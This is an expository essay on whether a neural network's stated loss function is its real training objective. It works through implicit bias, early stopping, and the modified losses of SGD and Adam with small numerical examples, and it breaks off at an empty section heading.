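# Whether the stated loss function is the actual objective of training

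## What training computes, and what "objective" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer changes the parameters a little at a time, often over hundreds of thousands of steps, until the network's outputs are close to what its designers want. People usually describe this process as minimization, in which the designers write a loss function that scores how wrong the outputs are, and the computer searches for parameters with a low score. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is a Loss Function?* gives "objective function" as another name for the loss function.

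Not everyone accepts that identification. The step size, the random order of the data, the stopping point and the rule for turning a score into a parameter change all affect the trained network, but none of them is part of the loss function. This raises the question of whether training aims at the stated loss, which depends on what "aiming at" could mean for a process of this kind.

### One step of training

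Suppose a network is trained to name the animal in a photograph, using photographs labeled with the correct names. Each training step starts with a small random sample of these photographs, called a minibatch. The network computes a prediction for each photograph, such as a probability of 0.7 for "cat". The loss function takes the prediction and the correct name and returns a number that is larger for worse predictions. The average of these numbers over the minibatch is the loss for that step. The term "stated loss" here means the function given in the training code or the paper as the quantity to minimize.

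Next the computer works out the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, each entry being the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. Then comes the update. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it, the program multiplies the gradient by a small positive number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the current parameters. With w for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate:

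w ← w − η ∇L(w)

A new minibatch follows, and the whole thing repeats.

Training subtracts the gradient because, among all short steps of equal length, the one pointing exactly against the gradient lowers the loss most. According to Princeton University's lecture notes *gradient-based optimization and its analysis*, the change in the loss for a short step is roughly the gradient's length times the step's length times the cosine of the angle between them. That cosine is lowest, at −1, when the step points exactly against the gradient.

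The step must be short because the argument treats the loss as a tilted plane, and the loss is curved. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) guarantees that an update lowers the training loss only when the learning rate η is small enough. How small depends on the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes along a given direction (the second derivative). Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* uses the valley 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², whose curvature is 0.2 along the flat floor and 4 up the steep sides. On a bowl-shaped function like this, gradient descent overshoots by more with each step once η exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, so the limit here is 0.5. The largest curvature at the current parameters is called the sharpness.

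Plain gradient descent computes the gradient on all the training data at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a minibatch instead, mainly to save computation. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million images with 450,000 updates on minibatches of 256; the same number of updates on the full data would need 5,000 times the computation. The minibatch gradient is correct on average, but noise makes each one somewhat inaccurate. Theorists often study gradient flow, the smooth path that the parameters would follow if the steps were infinitely small and used all the data. Nobody trains real networks with this idealization, but it is far easier to prove things about.

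Regularizers and early stopping also change where training ends up. A regularizer is a term added to the loss to favour some parameters over others; a common one is a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters, which favours small values. Early stopping means halting training before the loss reaches its lowest point, typically when the error on examples kept out of training stops improving. The two often serve the same purpose, but only the regularizer appears in the stated loss.

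### A problem with a line of perfect answers

The gap between the stated loss and the outcome appears even in a model with two parameters. The model multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. Its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the answer 5, so the prediction is w₁ + 2w₂ and the stated loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)².

Every pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has a loss of exactly zero. These pairs form a straight line, but they are very different models and give different outputs on a new input. The norm in the table is the pair's distance from (0, 0).

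| Parameters (w₁, w₂) | Loss | Norm | Prediction for the new inputs 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | 2.24 | 5 |
| (0, 2.5) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (3, 1) | 0 | 3.16 | 10 |
| (5, 0) | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Suppose gradient descent starts from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1. The first prediction is 0, the error is −5, and the gradient is the error times the inputs, (−5, −10). The first update therefore moves the parameters to (0.5, 1). Each update halves the error, so the parameters move next to (0.75, 1.5), then to (0.875, 1.75), and converge to (1, 2). Any learning rate for which the steps converge leads to the same point. The curvature across the line is 5, so the learning rate must be below 2/5. The general result in *Iterative regularization for low complexity regularizers* (2022) covers every learning rate below this limit and shows that steps starting from zero converge to the solution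 with the smallest norm.

The loss depends on the parameters only through w₁ + 2w₂, so its gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent therefore stays on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). This line is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so the two meet at the solution nearest the origin. Starting from (3, 0), gradient descent instead ends at (3.4, 0.8), the solution nearest to (3, 0).

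The stated loss is the same at (1, 2) and (5, 0), so the preference for (1, 2) comes from the training procedure and the starting point. Such a preference is called implicit bias. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls it implicit regularization and gives a result that explains the name. When the regularizer (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) is added to the loss and λ shrinks to zero, the minimum approaches the same smallest-norm solution that gradient descent from zero reaches without the regularizer. In this example, early stopping also corresponds to a regularizer. Stopping after the first step of the run above leaves the parameters at (0.5, 1), which is also the minimum of the regularized loss when λ = 5.

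The bias also depends on how the programmer parameterizes the model. If we replace w₁ with u₁² and w₂ with u₂² and train u₁ and u₂ instead, each w changes at a rate proportional to its current value. A w near zero therefore barely changes, and once one w is larger than the other, the gap widens. Zhao shows that gradient flow from a very small, equal, positive start then approaches the solution with the smallest sum w₁ + w₂ among those without negative entries, which here is (0, 2.5). If both w's start at 0.01, the flow ends near (0.16, 2.42), and if they start at 0.0001, it ends closer, near (0.016, 2.49). The data, the loss and the possible predictions on the training example are unchanged, but the trained model gives a different answer on new inputs.

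Results from a two-parameter toy run as a smooth flow may not apply to actual training, but some of the analysis does extend further. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends it from gradient flow to the finite steps of gradient descent and SGD, where step size influences which solution training reaches. The paper studies models related to the squared model above, in which each weight is a product of several trained numbers, one per layer. These models are still linear in their inputs. For nonlinear networks, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a complete formula only for one or two artificial neurons, on data with sufficiently many dimensions. The starting condition seems to apply widely, since a model with more parameters than data typically has many parameter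 settings with equally low loss.

### Five things "the objective of training" can mean

The example makes it easier to separate senses of the phrase that ordinary usage runs together.

It can mean the function written down. Here that is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and there is no mystery about it, since anyone can open the code and look. (Even "loss" is not quite a single notion: writers on alignment use it in at least four ways, from the computation inside the machine to something a trained system might care about.)

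"Objective" can also mean the function that the updates actually follow. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes the loss as fixing a landscape, and the optimizer, the rule that computes the updates, as fixing the arrows along which the parameters move across it. Different arrows on the same landscape can amount to following different functions. For instance, with steps of finite size, SGD on average follows a path close to the gradient flow of a modified loss, which is the stated loss plus a correction. There can also be a second function without any correction. *Iterative regularization for low complexity regularizers* points out that the steps in the smallest-norm problem are, after a change of variables, gradient descent on another function. In the example, this function is (5/2)y² + 5y, where y is a single number, w₁ = −y and w₂ = −2y. Its minimum is at y = −1, which gives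 (1, 2). The paper calls the implicit bias "not so implicit". The function comes from restating the problem as "find the shortest solution", which explicitly includes the norm missing from the stated loss.

A third candidate is the state that training settles in, regardless of the stated loss function. In the example, that state is the point (1, 2), but training doesn't always settle at a point. With a constant learning rate and noisy minibatches, the parameters keep moving around in a region near the minimum, which Dive into Deep Learning calls a noise ball. The book tests the size of this effect on 1,500 wind-tunnel measurements. Theory predicted an average loss inside the region about 0.0041 above the minimum at a learning rate of 0.05, and about half that at 0.025. Simulations gave 0.0042 or 0.0043 at the higher rate and 0.0021 at the lower. The noise ball vanishes when a model can fit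 every example exactly. According to the textbook, image classifiers trained for many passes over their data come close to this condition, but large language models trained in a single pass do not. In other cases, the parameters never settle even without noise. If the loss is e^(−a) for a single parameter a, it keeps falling as a grows, and gradient flow starting from zero takes a to log(1 + t) after time t. When classifiers are trained on separable data with losses of this shape, their parameters grow without limit, and only the direction of the parameters converges.

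People who train the two-parameter model want good predictions for inputs like 3 and 1, since they already know the answer for 1 and 2. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* calls the goals of optimization and of deep learning "fundamentally different", because optimization reduces the error on the training data, while practitioners want low error on data the model has not seen. They sometimes build this preference into the training procedure without writing it into the loss. For example, in an experiment with small networks and scrambled images of handwritten digits, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, used the error on test data to decide when to stop training on each task.

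Lastly, the phrase can mean a goal that the process itself pursues, which is the most demanding sense because it treats training as something like an agent. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (Vastola, Gershman and Rajan, 2025) develops a version of this idea. It models a learner that seeks a low loss but incurs a penalty for moving, equal to the squared length of the step divided by 2η. If the learner looks one step ahead and treats the loss as a tilted plane, its best move is the gradient descent update. If it plans further ahead, the best rule includes momentum, a tendency to continue in the direction of earlier steps. If it is uncertain about the shape of the loss, the result is rules like Adam, a widely used optimizer. The derivation assumes the goal, so it shows that a learner with that goal would use gradient descent but doesn't establish that a training run has the goal.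 A goal held by the finished network would be separate, since the network is a product of training and could in principle pursue something else.

### Where the disagreement lies

There are five views about which of these senses is the real objective. The most familiar is that the objective is the stated loss, and everything else affects only how well training minimizes it. A second view is that training minimizes an unwritten loss, which combines the stated loss with the effects of step size, noise and update rule. A third is that training is a form of inference, whose target is a probability distribution over parameters rather than a minimum. A fourth is that the objective is whatever practitioners want to achieve, and the stated loss is a proxy they would willingly replace. The fifth is that at least some training has no determinate objective, because no single function accounts for its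 updates.

People who hold these different views can agree on every number in a training run and still disagree on four questions. The first is whether the path of the parameters could ever reveal a single objective, or whether several would always fit it. The second is how much the unstated part of training changes the networks that people actually build. The third is whether something can pursue a goal if there is no fact about exactly which goal it is. The fourth is whether "the training objective" refers to one thing. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, uses that phrase when it divides the problem, as it commonly does, into an outer part, whether the training objective matches what the designers want, and an inner part, whether the trained model's own goal matches the training objective.

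## The view that the stated loss is the objective

The most familiar of the five views is also the easiest to defend. The training code contains one function that the computer evaluates and differentiates at every step, and when designers replace it, the trained model changes in ways they can work out beforehand. Suppose a model must answer a question with a single number, and the training data contain the answers 1, 2 and 9. Training moves the number to the mean, 4, if the loss is squared error, and to the median, 2, if it is absolute error. Using a different small learning rate or order of examples affects how soon the number gets there and how much it fluctuates on the way, but not whether it ends up at the mean or the median.

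Most of what researchers can prove or forecast about training is also about this function. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that if a linear classifier can get every training example right, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate brings the loss to zero from any starting point. Scaling laws forecast how good a larger model will be, using a formula for the loss. Zhao gives the basic form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is the amount of compute, data or parameters, L∞ is a floor, and A and α are positive constants fitted to experiments. Developers plan with such formulas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best known, the Chinchilla law of 2022, which gives the loss as a function of the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). Developers look for the pair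 with the lowest predicted loss within a fixed compute budget.

The loss in a scaling law is measured on new text, while the training code minimizes the loss on the training data. The two are nearly equal when a model is trained on each text only once, because every minibatch is then new to it.

Defenders of this view can treat implicit bias as a way of breaking ties. In the two-parameter model, (1, 2) and (5, 0) both had zero loss, so the preference for (1, 2) did not conflict with minimising the loss. That is correct, but tied models can behave very differently on new inputs, so the loss can be the objective and still leave much of a model's behaviour undetermined.

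Training sometimes ends with a higher loss than it could have reached. Defenders of this view reply that falling short of an aim doesn't mean lacking it. If a chess player blunders away her queen, we still say she was trying to win, because that aim explains most of her moves and she would take the blunder back if she could. By this reasoning, a run that ends at a loss of 0.3 when 0.1 was possible was a poor attempt at minimizing the loss rather than a successful attempt at something else.

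One weakness of the analogy is that blunders are haphazard, while training often departs from the stated loss in regular ways. If a player never gave up her queen, even when doing so would win, we might start to think she wanted to keep her queen as well as to win. We could ask her whether this was a preference or a bad habit, but we can't ask a training run. So the reply establishes that falling short is compatible with having an aim, but we need other evidence to show that the aim is the stated loss.

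### A loss with no lowest point

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Data are linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every example right. Doubling that classifier's weights makes it more confident in every correct answer, which lowers the loss. Cross-entropy on such data therefore has no minimizer, like the one-parameter loss e^(−a) earlier.

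Soudry and colleagues prove that the direction of the weights still converges to the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. An example's margin is the amount by which the classifier's score falls on the correct side of zero. The loss function has no explicit term for margins or for the length of the weights. They also prove that after t steps the length of the weights grows like log t, while the gap between their direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks at a rate of about 1/log t.

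A small example shows why this happens. A classifier has two weights, and a positive score means class A. One training example, (1, 0), belongs to class A, and the other, (0, −2), belongs to class B, so the margins are w₁ and 2w₂. The loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), which behaves like cross-entropy when the margins are large. Gradient flow from (0, 0) gives w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t). The maximum-margin direction makes the two margins equal, so its ratio w₂/w₁ is 0.5.

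| Time t | Loss | Margins (w₁ and 2w₂) | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 and 1.61 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 4.62 and 5.99 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.00012 | 9.21 and 10.60 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000012 | 13.82 and 15.20 | 0.55 |

Each example pulls on the weights with a strength proportional to e^(−margin), so an example whose margin falls behind pulls much harder and catches up. The gap between the margins therefore settles, here at log 4, or about 1.39. The margins keep growing like log t, so the gap shrinks relative to them like 1/log t. In this example, halving the remaining distance to 0.5 therefore means squaring the training time. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. With many examples, only those with the smallest margin still affect the weights noticeably in the end.

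The defender can answer the objection about the missing minimum by pointing out that trying to make a number as small as possible doesn't require a smallest number to exist, and that the loss does approach zero. The loss also largely determines the direction of the weights. Among weights of one large, fixed length, the loss is lowest near the maximum-margin direction, because the examples with the smallest margins contribute almost all of it. But the loss doesn't specify how to measure length, so it doesn't fully determine the direction. Gradient descent in effect uses ordinary distance, while coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, uses the sum of absolute values and ends up in a different direction. Soudry and colleagues also found that Adam did not reach the ordinary maximum-margin direction in their test.

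Soudry and colleagues' experiment with a deep network better supports the view that the stated loss is the objective. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Between 50 and 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The loss on held-out photographs rose from 0.52 to 1.18, although the share that the network misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They attribute the rise to the growing weights, which make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. Only the training loss fell at every measurement they report.

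### Stopping before the minimum

Early stopping poses the opposite problem, since there may be a minimum that training never reaches. The effect can be calculated exactly for linear regression with squared error, where the loss is a bowl with a fixed curvature along each of its principal directions. Let λ be one of these curvatures (in the two-parameter example it was the strength of a penalty). By time t, gradient flow from zero has covered a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the distance to the minimum in that direction. Ridge regression, which adds a squared-norm penalty to the squared error, also falls short of the original minimum. With a penalty of strength 1/t, its solution covers a fraction λt/(λt + 1) of that distance.

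| λt | Stopped gradient flow | Ridge regression | Penalty that would match the stopped flow, as a multiple of 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 0.00045 |

The two methods nearly agree in the shallow directions. In the steep ones, stopped flow has almost reached the minimum of the squared error, while ridge regression is still 9% short. A single penalty strength could reproduce the stopped run exactly in the two-parameter model because only one curvature mattered there, but no single strength can do so with several curvatures. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that the stopped parameters minimize the squared error plus a penalty whose strength varies by direction and depends on the data and the stopping time.

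The two methods are still close in accuracy. Ali and colleagues measure risk, the expected squared distance between the estimated parameters and the true ones. Gradient flow stopped at any time t has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with penalty 1/t. When each method uses its best setting and risk is averaged over true parameters with no favoured direction, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 parameters, it was 1.004.

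In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that the weights at the end of training minimize the stated loss plus an unknown penalty. They estimate this penalty from the gradient that remains when training stops. Someone who believes in an unwritten loss will see the penalty as part of the real objective, but Rudoler, Tan and colleagues call the minimum hypothetical because training uses only the stated loss.

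I think the defender has the stronger argument. The matching penalty weakens as t grows, so if it were part of the objective, a last-minute decision to train for twice as long would change the objective of all the earlier steps, even though the steps themselves would be the same. Training can stop at a point that was not its objective, just as a chess player can run out of time in a position she was not playing for.

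Early stopping is also not equivalent to ridge regression. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that the error of well-stopped gradient descent is always at most a constant factor larger than that of ridge regression, while on some problems even the best ridge penalty does far worse than gradient descent as the data grow. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) describes a setting where the ranking is reversed, and the best penalty comes close to the benchmark while the best stopping time usually cannot.

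The view is harder to defend when the stopping rule uses a function other than the stated loss. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study such a case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. Their labels are noisy, so no classifier can be right about all new data, but the model has enough parameters to separate the training examples anyway. If gradient descent continues forever, the expected loss on new data grows without bound. If it stops at the right time, that loss approaches the best possible value as the training set grows, and the model's probabilities approach the true ones. The proof chooses the stopping time using knowledge of the true model. Practitioners lack that knowledge, so they use held-out data instead.

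When held-out data determine which model to keep, the training loss still determines every update. A defender of this view can still say that the updates are meant to minimize the stated loss, but the procedure as a whole also selects models by a second function, computed on the held-out data.

### Stopping when the budget runs out

Developers of large language models usually stop training when more compute would bring sharply diminishing returns. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) says scaling laws imply that training should end at that point, whether or not the model has converged. *EfficientLLM* (2025) reports that Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended spending a fixed budget on a very large model and stopping well short of convergence. The loss is typically still falling when training stops. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language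 Model Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that the decline slows abruptly early in training and then follows a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely train deployed models at the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the lowest loss for the training budget. They prefer a smaller model trained on more text because it is cheaper to run.

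None of this is a serious problem for the defender. Seeking the lowest loss achievable within a budget is still an aim stated in terms of the loss, with the budget as a constraint. But the easy case may become less common. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites estimates that the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold a year and the text on the web by only 3%, which gives developers a reason to train on the same text repeatedly. In an extreme test, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the loss on held-out text was lowest after 16 of 100 epochs and then rose. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as the models grew. When developers repeat text, they again need held-out text to decide when to stop.

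### What belongs in the statement of the objective

The view also needs a rule for what counts as part of the stated loss. Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. With plain SGD, this is the same as adding a squared-norm penalty to the loss, so two programmers can put it in different places and get identical runs. (With Adam the two versions differ, because Adam rescales the gradient of the penalty along with the rest.)

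*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2021) cites Li and Arora's proof that SGD with weight decay is equivalent to SGD without it if the learning rate follows an exponential schedule. The proof applies to networks with normalization layers, whose outputs stay the same when all the weights in a layer are scaled by the same factor. Such a network can produce the same outputs with arbitrarily small weights, so the penalty can't favour some outputs over others. For these networks, it makes sense to treat weight decay as a control on step size rather than as part of the objective.

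This suggests that the defender could count something as part of the objective if it changes which model would be best if training could go on forever. Data weighting normally meets this test. If the answer 9 in the opening example counts double, the best single number under squared error rises from 4 to 5.25. Sampling an example more often has the same effect on average, so it shouldn't matter whether the weights appear in the loss function or in the code that loads the data. The test excludes the stopping rule, as the defender would want.

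On separable data, however, the test can exclude a weighting that changes every model anyone could train. If the second example in the classifier above counts a hundred times as much as the first, w₂/w₁ still approaches 0.5, so the weighting fails the test. But at t = 1,000,000 the ratio is 0.72, compared with 0.55 without the weighting. A defender who wants the objective to explain the models people can train has to state the weighting and the stopping time along with the loss.

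## The view that training minimizes an unstated loss: step size and minibatch noise

On the second view, the learning rate and the minibatches in effect add a term to the stated loss, and training minimizes the sum. When the learning rate is small, the extra term has a simple formula, derived by backward error analysis. This technique comes from the numerical study of differential equations. Given a problem and an approximate method for solving it, the technique can be used to find a slightly different problem that the method solves more accurately.

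### The modified loss of gradient descent

*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) treats gradient descent as an approximation of gradient flow, the smooth path that infinitely small steps would follow. The two paths separate because gradient flow responds continuously as the gradient changes, while gradient descent uses the gradient at the start of each step for the whole step.

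Let g be the gradient at the current parameters w, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Gradient flow sets off with velocity −g. As the parameters move, this velocity changes at the rate Hg, so after time η the flow has reached

w − ηg + (η²/2)Hg,

plus terms of order η³. One step of gradient descent reaches w − ηg, without the last term. To find a flow that matches the step, Barrett and Dherin add a correction of −(η/2)Hg to the velocity. Over time η, it contributes −(η²/2)Hg, which cancels the unwanted term.

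The correction is itself a gradient. Differentiating the squared length of the gradient, ‖∇L‖², gives 2Hg, so the corrected velocity is

−g − (η/2)Hg = −∇( L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² ).

The function in brackets is the modified loss. Its second term penalizes steep places, and Barrett and Dherin call the effect implicit gradient regularization.

The formula is easy to check on L = w²/2, whose gradient is w. With η = 0.2, the modified loss is 0.55w². The table gives the factor by which each process multiplies w.

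| Learning rate | One step of gradient descent | Gradient flow for the same time | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8187 | 0.8025 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9048 | 0.9003 |

Halving the learning rate divides the error of plain gradient flow by about four and the error of the modified flow by about eight, as expected for errors of order η² and η³.

The correction −(η/2)Hg is zero wherever g is zero, so every stationary point of the stated loss is also a stationary point of the modified loss. Barrett and Dherin prove that local minima of a non-negative loss remain local minima. In the example, both functions are lowest at w = 0, and the correction changes only how fast training approaches that point. So far, someone who thinks the stated loss is the objective can dismiss the correction as a detail of how training reaches the minimum.

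### When the path decides the destination

The path training takes matters more when the loss has many minima. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that multiplies its input by two parameters, a and b. If the input and the correct answer are both 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum. Gradient flow never changes a² − b². A gradient descent step of size η changes a to a + ηrb and b to b + ηra, where r = 1 − ab is the error. This multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², so training with larger steps tends to end nearer to a = b. The sharpness at these minima is a² + b², which is lowest when a = b.

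Starting from a = 4 and b = 1, gradient flow ends at a minimum with a sharpness of 15.1. Gradient descent ends at 14.8 with a learning rate of 0.05 and at 13.3 with 0.1. The loss is zero in all three cases. (In the earlier model with prediction w₁ + 2w₂, the correction lay along the same line as the gradient, so it couldn't change the destination.)

To look for the effect in real networks, Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with layers of 50 to 1,600 units and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. They compared the networks that fit the training data perfectly, measuring each at the point in training when its test accuracy was highest. Networks trained with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy, and were more robust when the researchers multiplied their parameters by random noise.

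The learning rate affects many things besides the penalty, so these correlations alone are weak evidence. Barrett and Dherin therefore also added the penalty directly to the loss of a ResNet-18 image classifier, and its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than 12%. Their claim that larger networks receive more of this regularization is less convincing. They measured the mean squared gradient per parameter, and dividing by the number of parameters tends to make this measure smaller for larger networks. The modified loss contains the total squared gradient instead, and its formula doesn't include network size.

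### Minibatches move the resting point

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, carry the analysis over to SGD. They assume that each epoch uses every example once, in m minibatches that come in random order, and they compare the whole epoch with gradient flow lasting for time mη. The gradient of each minibatch depends on where the earlier ones have moved the parameters. On average over all orders, any minibatch comes after any other half of the time, and this nearly reproduces the (η²/2)Hg term of gradient flow, with mη in place of η. The difference is that no minibatch ever comes before itself. The terms missing for this reason add up to the gradient of a penalty, and the modified loss becomes

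L + (η/4) × the mean of ‖∇Lₖ‖² over the minibatches,

where Lₖ is the loss on minibatch k. The mean squared minibatch gradient equals ‖∇L‖² plus the variance of the minibatch gradients. At a minimum of L the first part is zero, but the variance usually isn't, unless the model fits every example exactly. SGD can therefore come to rest around a point that is not a minimum of the stated loss.

Suppose two minibatches have losses w²/2 and 3(w − 1)²/2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The stated loss is their average, which is lowest at w = 0.75. The minibatch gradients there are 0.75 and −0.75, so they cancel. The mean squared gradient is lowest at w = 0.9, so the penalty on it moves the minimum of the modified loss from 0.75 to 0.767.

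SGD's behaviour can be calculated exactly. A step on the first minibatch turns w into 0.9w, and a step on the second turns it into 0.7w + 0.3. An epoch turns w into 0.63w + 0.3 or 0.63w + 0.27, depending on the order. With random orders, the average of w at the ends of epochs settles at 0.770. The modified loss accounts for about four fifths of the shift from 0.75.

However, the prediction is for an average over minibatch orders. In a single run, the values at the ends of epochs scatter around 0.770 with a standard deviation of 0.019, about as large as the shift. Smith and colleagues show that a run can track the modified loss without this averaging if every second epoch reverses the minibatch order, but the usual practice is to reshuffle the minibatches.

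### Writing the penalty into the loss

Smith and colleagues tested their formula by making the penalty explicit. They trained a small Wide-ResNet, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with minibatches of 32. With the ordinary loss, test accuracy was highest at a learning rate of 2⁻⁶, which was 16 times the rate that gave the best training accuracy. They then fixed the learning rate at 2⁻⁹, where the implicit penalty is small, and added the penalty to the loss at varying strengths. Test accuracy was now highest when the added penalty was as strong as the implicit penalty at a learning rate of 2⁻⁶. This is the best evidence in either paper that large steps improve test accuracy through the penalty, because the formula predicted the best penalty strength and the experiment could have shown that prediction to be wrong.

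A second experiment tested the penalty against an older explanation based on the random noise in SGD. Smith and colleagues took n smaller steps in a row on each minibatch before moving to the next. For a given total step, this leaves the noise roughly unchanged but makes the penalty n times weaker. In a larger Wide-ResNet, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per minibatch to 88.8% with 16, even though taking 16 steps meant making 16 times as many updates.

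Both results fit the formula better than its derivation gives reason to expect. The derivation assumes that mη, the number of minibatches in an epoch times the learning rate, is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. In the first experiment, which used CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, mη was about 24 at the best learning rate. The agreement is therefore an empirical finding about these networks, and the proof doesn't guarantee it for others.

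The penalty also gives a reason for practitioners' existing rule of scaling the learning rate in proportion to the minibatch size. When minibatches are small, the variance of their gradients is inversely proportional to their size, so the penalty's strength depends on the learning rate divided by the minibatch size. Smith and colleagues found that different minibatch sizes gave similar test accuracy when this ratio stayed the same.

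### Adam usually has the opposite bias

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Two numbers just below 1, β for the gradient and ρ for its square, set how slowly the averages forget old values. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derive the correction for this rule. For most of a run on the full data, the modified loss is approximately

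L + (η/2) × [ (1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) ] × ‖∇L‖₁,

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With the common settings β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999 = −1,980. The extra term is negative, so it favours large gradients, whereas the corresponding term for gradient descent penalizes them.

Adam doesn't follow the gradient flow of this function either. Each parameter moves against its own slope in the modified loss, at a speed equal to the size of its entry in the modified gradient divided by the size of its entry in the original gradient. The modified loss therefore still falls along the path, but the path is not the steepest one. Late in training, the gradients can become tiny compared with the constant that Adam uses to avoid dividing by zero, and the correction then becomes a penalty on squared gradients. Between these two regimes,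 the bracket differs from parameter to parameter, and the correction is in general not the gradient of any function. The view that training minimizes a single unstated loss therefore has weaker support for Adam than for SGD.

Cattaneo and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. Higher values of ρ were associated with larger gradients and lower test accuracy, and higher values of β with the opposite, as the formula predicts. They excluded settings that made training unstable. They suggest this result may be one reason Adam often generalizes worse than SGD. They also note that Adam often does better than SGD on transformers, the architecture behind language models, and that their explanation is incomplete there.

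### Entropic forces and symmetry

In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) interpret the modified loss of SGD in physical terms. They treat the stated loss, plus any weight decay, as energy and the penalty on minibatch gradients as an effective entropy. They call the total the entropic loss and call the penalty's push on the parameters an entropic force.

Their main result concerns symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave every output the same. In the model with two multiplied parameters, doubling a and halving b is such a change. The stated loss is the same at both settings, but the penalty can differ, because the gradient with respect to a is proportional to b and the gradient with respect to b is proportional to a. Suppose the training data contain the same input twice, with the answers 0 and 2. The best prediction is 1, but for any prediction at least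 one of the two errors is 1 or more in size. Each SGD step multiplies a² − b² by 1 minus η² times the squared error, so with a small learning rate η this difference keeps shrinking towards zero, wherever training started. Full-batch gradient descent stops when ab = 1 and keeps whatever difference remains.

Ziyin and colleagues prove that the entropic loss breaks almost every continuous symmetry in this way, except those that preserve the length of the parameter vector, such as rotations. It does not break discrete symmetries, such as swapping two neurons. In networks with the common ReLU activation and no weight decay, every layer has the same mean squared gradient at any minimum of the entropic loss. They also prove that two deep linear networks, even of different sizes, have the same hidden representations at the minimum, up to rotation and scale. Almost all minima of the stated loss lack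 this property, so the unwritten term determines something that the stated loss does not.

Ziyin and colleagues also qualify a claim by Barrett and Dherin, who expect the penalty to lead training towards flat minima. The penalty acts on gradients rather than on curvature, so reducing it does not always reduce curvature. In a two-layer linear network, they show that the minimum of the entropic loss can be arbitrarily sharp if some outputs have much noisier labels than others. In one run of such a network, sharpness and the entropy term also rose together late in training. Ziyin and colleagues attribute this to corrections of higher order in η, which their formula omits.

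### Graph networks, where the minibatches change the problem

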